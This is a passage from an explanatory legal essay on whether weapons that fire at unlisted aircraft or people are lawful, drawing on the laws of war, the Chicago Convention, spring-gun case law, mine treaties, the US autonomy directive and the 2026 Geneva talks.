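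Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as having surrendered or being too badly wounded to fight. The protection ends if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape. Article 42 protects people, other than airborne troops, who parachute from an aircraft in distress. If they land in enemy territory, the enemy must give them a chance to surrender, unless they are clearly carrying out a hostile act.

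A sensor may be unable to distinguish an ejected pilot from a paratrooper, because both are people under parachutes. The best clue is usually what happened a minute earlier, such as a damaged aircraft disappearing from the radar. A system that discards an object's history when its label changes would lose that clue.

Surrender is also difficult to recognise. There is no single agreed sign for it, and the ICRC notes that states disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk. To a sensor, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one preparing to fire. The ICRC adds that using guns that can't recognise surrender or wounds, especially using many of them, could in some circumstances break the separate ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

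The ICRC also makes a broader argument that is directly relevant to the registry rule. It argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when someone switches the weapon on, because that is the last moment a person can judge whether the attack is lawful. That person must therefore consider everything that could trigger the weapon, throughout the area and for as long as it stays on. If they don't know what besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it, then in the ICRC's view switching it on is an indiscriminate attack.

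On this view, a registry rule is unlawful in almost all the places where it is most needed. The rule targets "anything that we have not listed", and a commander can't foresee what that will include unless other measures have already cleared the area. But the ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. A lawyer who treats each shot as a separate attack could give more weight to what a supervising operator learns after switching the weapon on.

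### Civil aircraft in flight

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 after it strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The following year, states added Article 3 *bis* to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The article, in force since 1998, declares that every state must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A state that intercepts a civil aircraft must not endanger it or the people aboard, but may order it to land if it is flying without permission.

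Under Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, a state may intercept a civil aircraft that is missing from the flight plans and order it to land, but may not shoot it down for that reason. It is unclear whether the article covers a state's own aircraft. Some lawyers read it as protecting only foreign ones, which would exclude a floatplane carrying missionaries that Peru shot down in 2001, because it was registered in Peru.

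The article leaves states' rights under the United Nations Charter unchanged, including the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". This exception would cover shooting down an airliner that hijackers were flying into a city. But the state has to show that there was an attack, and a missing transponder reply would be far from enough to prove one. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), which arose from US strikes on Iranian oil installations in the 1980s, the International Court of Justice put the burden of proving an attack on the United States.

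The law of self-defence between states doesn't determine what a government owes the passengers on an aircraft. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The court held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects in order to save other people.

In war, Article 89 of the Chicago Convention preserves the belligerents' freedom of action, so the laws of war mostly apply instead. States dispute how broad that exception is. In May 2025 the council of the UN's civil aviation agency found that Russia had breached its obligations when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, despite the fighting on the ground below, and Russia appealed. The United States settled Iran's case over Iran Air Flight 655 in 1996, agreeing to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without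 admitting legal liability, so no court ruled on whether the US captain's mistaken belief about the aircraft excused shooting it down.

### Spring guns

Long before radar existed, courts had to judge weapons that fire at anyone unlisted. *Bird v Holbrook* (1828) concerned a spring gun, a firearm that goes off when somebody touches a wire. The defendant grew valuable tulips in a walled garden near Bristol. After a theft, he set up a spring gun and put up no warning, because he wanted to catch the thief. A young man climbed the wall in daylight to fetch a neighbour's escaped peahen, and the gun badly injured his leg.

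The court held the gardener liable. One judge reasoned that the gardener couldn't even have arrested the young man if he had been there, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". Eight years earlier, in *Ilott v Wilkes*, a trespasser who knew that a wood contained spring guns lost his case. Parliament banned most spring guns in 1827, even with a warning, but allowed them inside houses at night.

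The Iowa Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Katko v Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney had suffered years of break-ins at an empty farmhouse, so they tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from it to the bedroom door. Marvin Katko broke in to look for old bottles and jars, and the shot tore away part of his leg. Unlike the peahen's rescuer, Katko was a thief, but the court still upheld an award of $30,000 to him. The law did not allow the Brineys to shoot him in person merely to protect an empty house, so it did not allow them to set a trap that would shoot him.

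American law also puts the risk of a mistake on the owner. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, someone who sets a spring gun escapes liability only if the intruder is *in fact* a person whom they could lawfully have shot. Somebody who is present and makes a reasonable mistake about an intruder may have a defence, but the owner of a spring gun doesn't, because nobody assessed the intruder before the gun fired.

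These cases concern private property in peacetime and don't bind an army in battle, where soldiers may shoot enemies who pose no immediate threat. The cases' principle applies to armies better than their results do. If a sentry at the fence would have to hold fire at an unidentified farmer, an officer gains no right to shoot the farmer by installing a gun that can't tell farmers from soldiers.

### The mine-ban treaty and the states leaving it

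The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, but it covers only munitions that the victim sets off. It does not cover mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, or sentry guns, which fire bullets instead of exploding. A member government can therefore install a gun that fires at anyone who walks past, subject to the general laws of war.

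Five members that border Russia have left the treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states argued that the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. They wanted their forces to be free to use any effective means of defence, and promised to keep following the laws of war. Finland also cited the long-term danger from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

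The argument is strongest for a small army with a long border, because mines can slow an invader while reserves arrive. But Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay in the treaty, so the threat alone didn't determine whether a country stayed. The mines may also remain after the threat has passed.

Ukraine's position is harder to defend legally. In July 2025 it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation during the war. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a member that withdraws during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends.

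The five states that left are still bound by the 1996 Amended Protocol II on mines. It allows long-lasting anti-personnel mines only in marked areas that are monitored by troops and protected by a fence or other barrier, to ensure the "effective exclusion of civilians". Elsewhere, at least 90% of the mines must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The closed-zone argument for sentry guns is similar, but the protocol also requires troops to monitor the area.

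### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's policy on weapons that choose targets by themselves, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, although many people think it does. According to Lawfare, it doesn't ban any particular type of weapon either. It mainly determines which weapons need an extra review.

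That review involves three senior officials before formal development begins and three before the weapon enters service. Many defences are exempt. An autonomous weapon doesn't need the review if an operator supervises it, it engages only "materiel targets" (objects, not people), and it protects a crewed ship, vehicle or base against very fast or very numerous attacks. Phalanx and Patriot appear to qualify in their automatic modes. A similar exemption covers the defence of drones and uncrewed vessels.

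A ship's registry rule could also be exempt from the full review if its purpose was to stop time-critical or massed attacks. A rule to fire at every slow, unlisted aircraft near a quiet base would be harder to exempt, because the attack would be neither. An autonomous sentry gun that shoots people would need the full review. The directive does not cover mines, even though they are the least discriminating autonomous weapons.

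The exemption covers only the senior review. Exempt weapons must still undergo realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and their operators must follow the law of war. A weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. Two of the directive's other requirements address failures in the earlier accidents. Displays must give clear feedback on the system's status, which the Gettysburg's crew lacked when their IFF was failing. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), crews must also learn the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions. The Patriot crews of 2003 had not learned that their software misclassified tracks.

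Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through review. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how strict the reviews are.

The directive may also be about to change, if it hasn't already. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 that it be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed yearly after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the risk to American and allied troops from a hasty revision, and asked how the department would reduce that risk if the new version shortened testing or curtailed operators' judgement (Gallego, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon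 has issued the update. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft dated 3 November (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), still cites the 2023 text, but that is only weak evidence that nothing has replaced it.

A separate memo that autumn was meant to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster approval could save lives at bases such as Tower 22, which had no weapon that could shoot down a drone, but it could also leave less time to find out what else the new weapons will shoot at.

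### The Geneva talks of November 2026

The ICRC wants a treaty to settle these questions. It proposes banning two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users can't adequately predict, and those that target people. All other autonomous weapons could engage only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. There would also be limits on where and for how long they operate, and a person would have to be able to step in and switch them off. The ICRC cites mines as a precedent, since governments first restricted them and later banned anti-personnel mines. It argues that a ban works best before such weapons spread.

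These limits would prohibit firing at an object only because it is missing from a registry, since "unlisted" is not a kind of military object. They would still allow Phalanx-style defences that detect the speed and course of a missile, as long as civilians stayed out of the area.

States discussed such rules in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

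*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account, describes how the text was weakened during the final night. A mandate to negotiate a binding protocol became a mandate to negotiate "an instrument". At about 2 a.m. the draft still mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 that phrase was gone, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", which Russia would not accept.

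A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The experts can now work on actual rules, but any one state can still block a binding result. This process is therefore unlikely to add any binding rule about unlisted objects until at least 2028.

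The experts have agreed to define lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood object that this is too broad, because wreckage from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. Iron Dome might then qualify when it fires automatically, although it aims only at rockets. Governments that rely on such defences have a reason to resist strict rules unless the text clearly exempts these systems.

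### Where the registry rule is lawful

The table applies the existing law, without the ICRC's proposals, to six uses of the rule.

| What the weapon fires at | Likely legal position | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlisted tracks that fly like missiles at a warship in wartime, far from civil air routes | Lawful | Hardly anything harmless fits, and there is no time for more checks |
| Every unlisted aircraft over a battle zone | Disputed | It depends on which checks were feasible and whether civil flights had stopped |
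| Every unlisted aircraft in peacetime | Unlawful | A missing record is not an armed attack |
| Anyone without a friendly tag in an inhabited area | Unlawful | Attackers must presume that a doubtful person is a civilian |
| Anyone inside a fenced and guarded military zone in wartime | Disputed | Civilians may be absent, but soldiers can still surrender or be wounded |
| Anyone who steps on a mine | Unlawful for members of the Mine Ban Treaty; others may use mines under conditions | The two mine agreements differ |

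The legal classification in the first row depends mostly on the missile-like flight path. If the crew removed that condition and kept only the list, the same weapon would move to the second row.

Declaring a closed zone helps in the disputed cases only if it keeps civilians out. Under the *San Remo Manual*, the same law applies inside a declared zone at sea as outside it, so an airliner that strays in keeps the legal protection it had outside. A commander also has to keep checking that the zone is clear of civilians, since a firing rule that was lawful during a missile attack can become unlawful when flights resume.

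A government that lets airliners keep flying, as Iran did on the night Flight 752 was shot down, can hardly argue that an unlisted aircraft must be hostile. The air defence unit should have expected airliners near Tehran's main airport, whatever its records showed.
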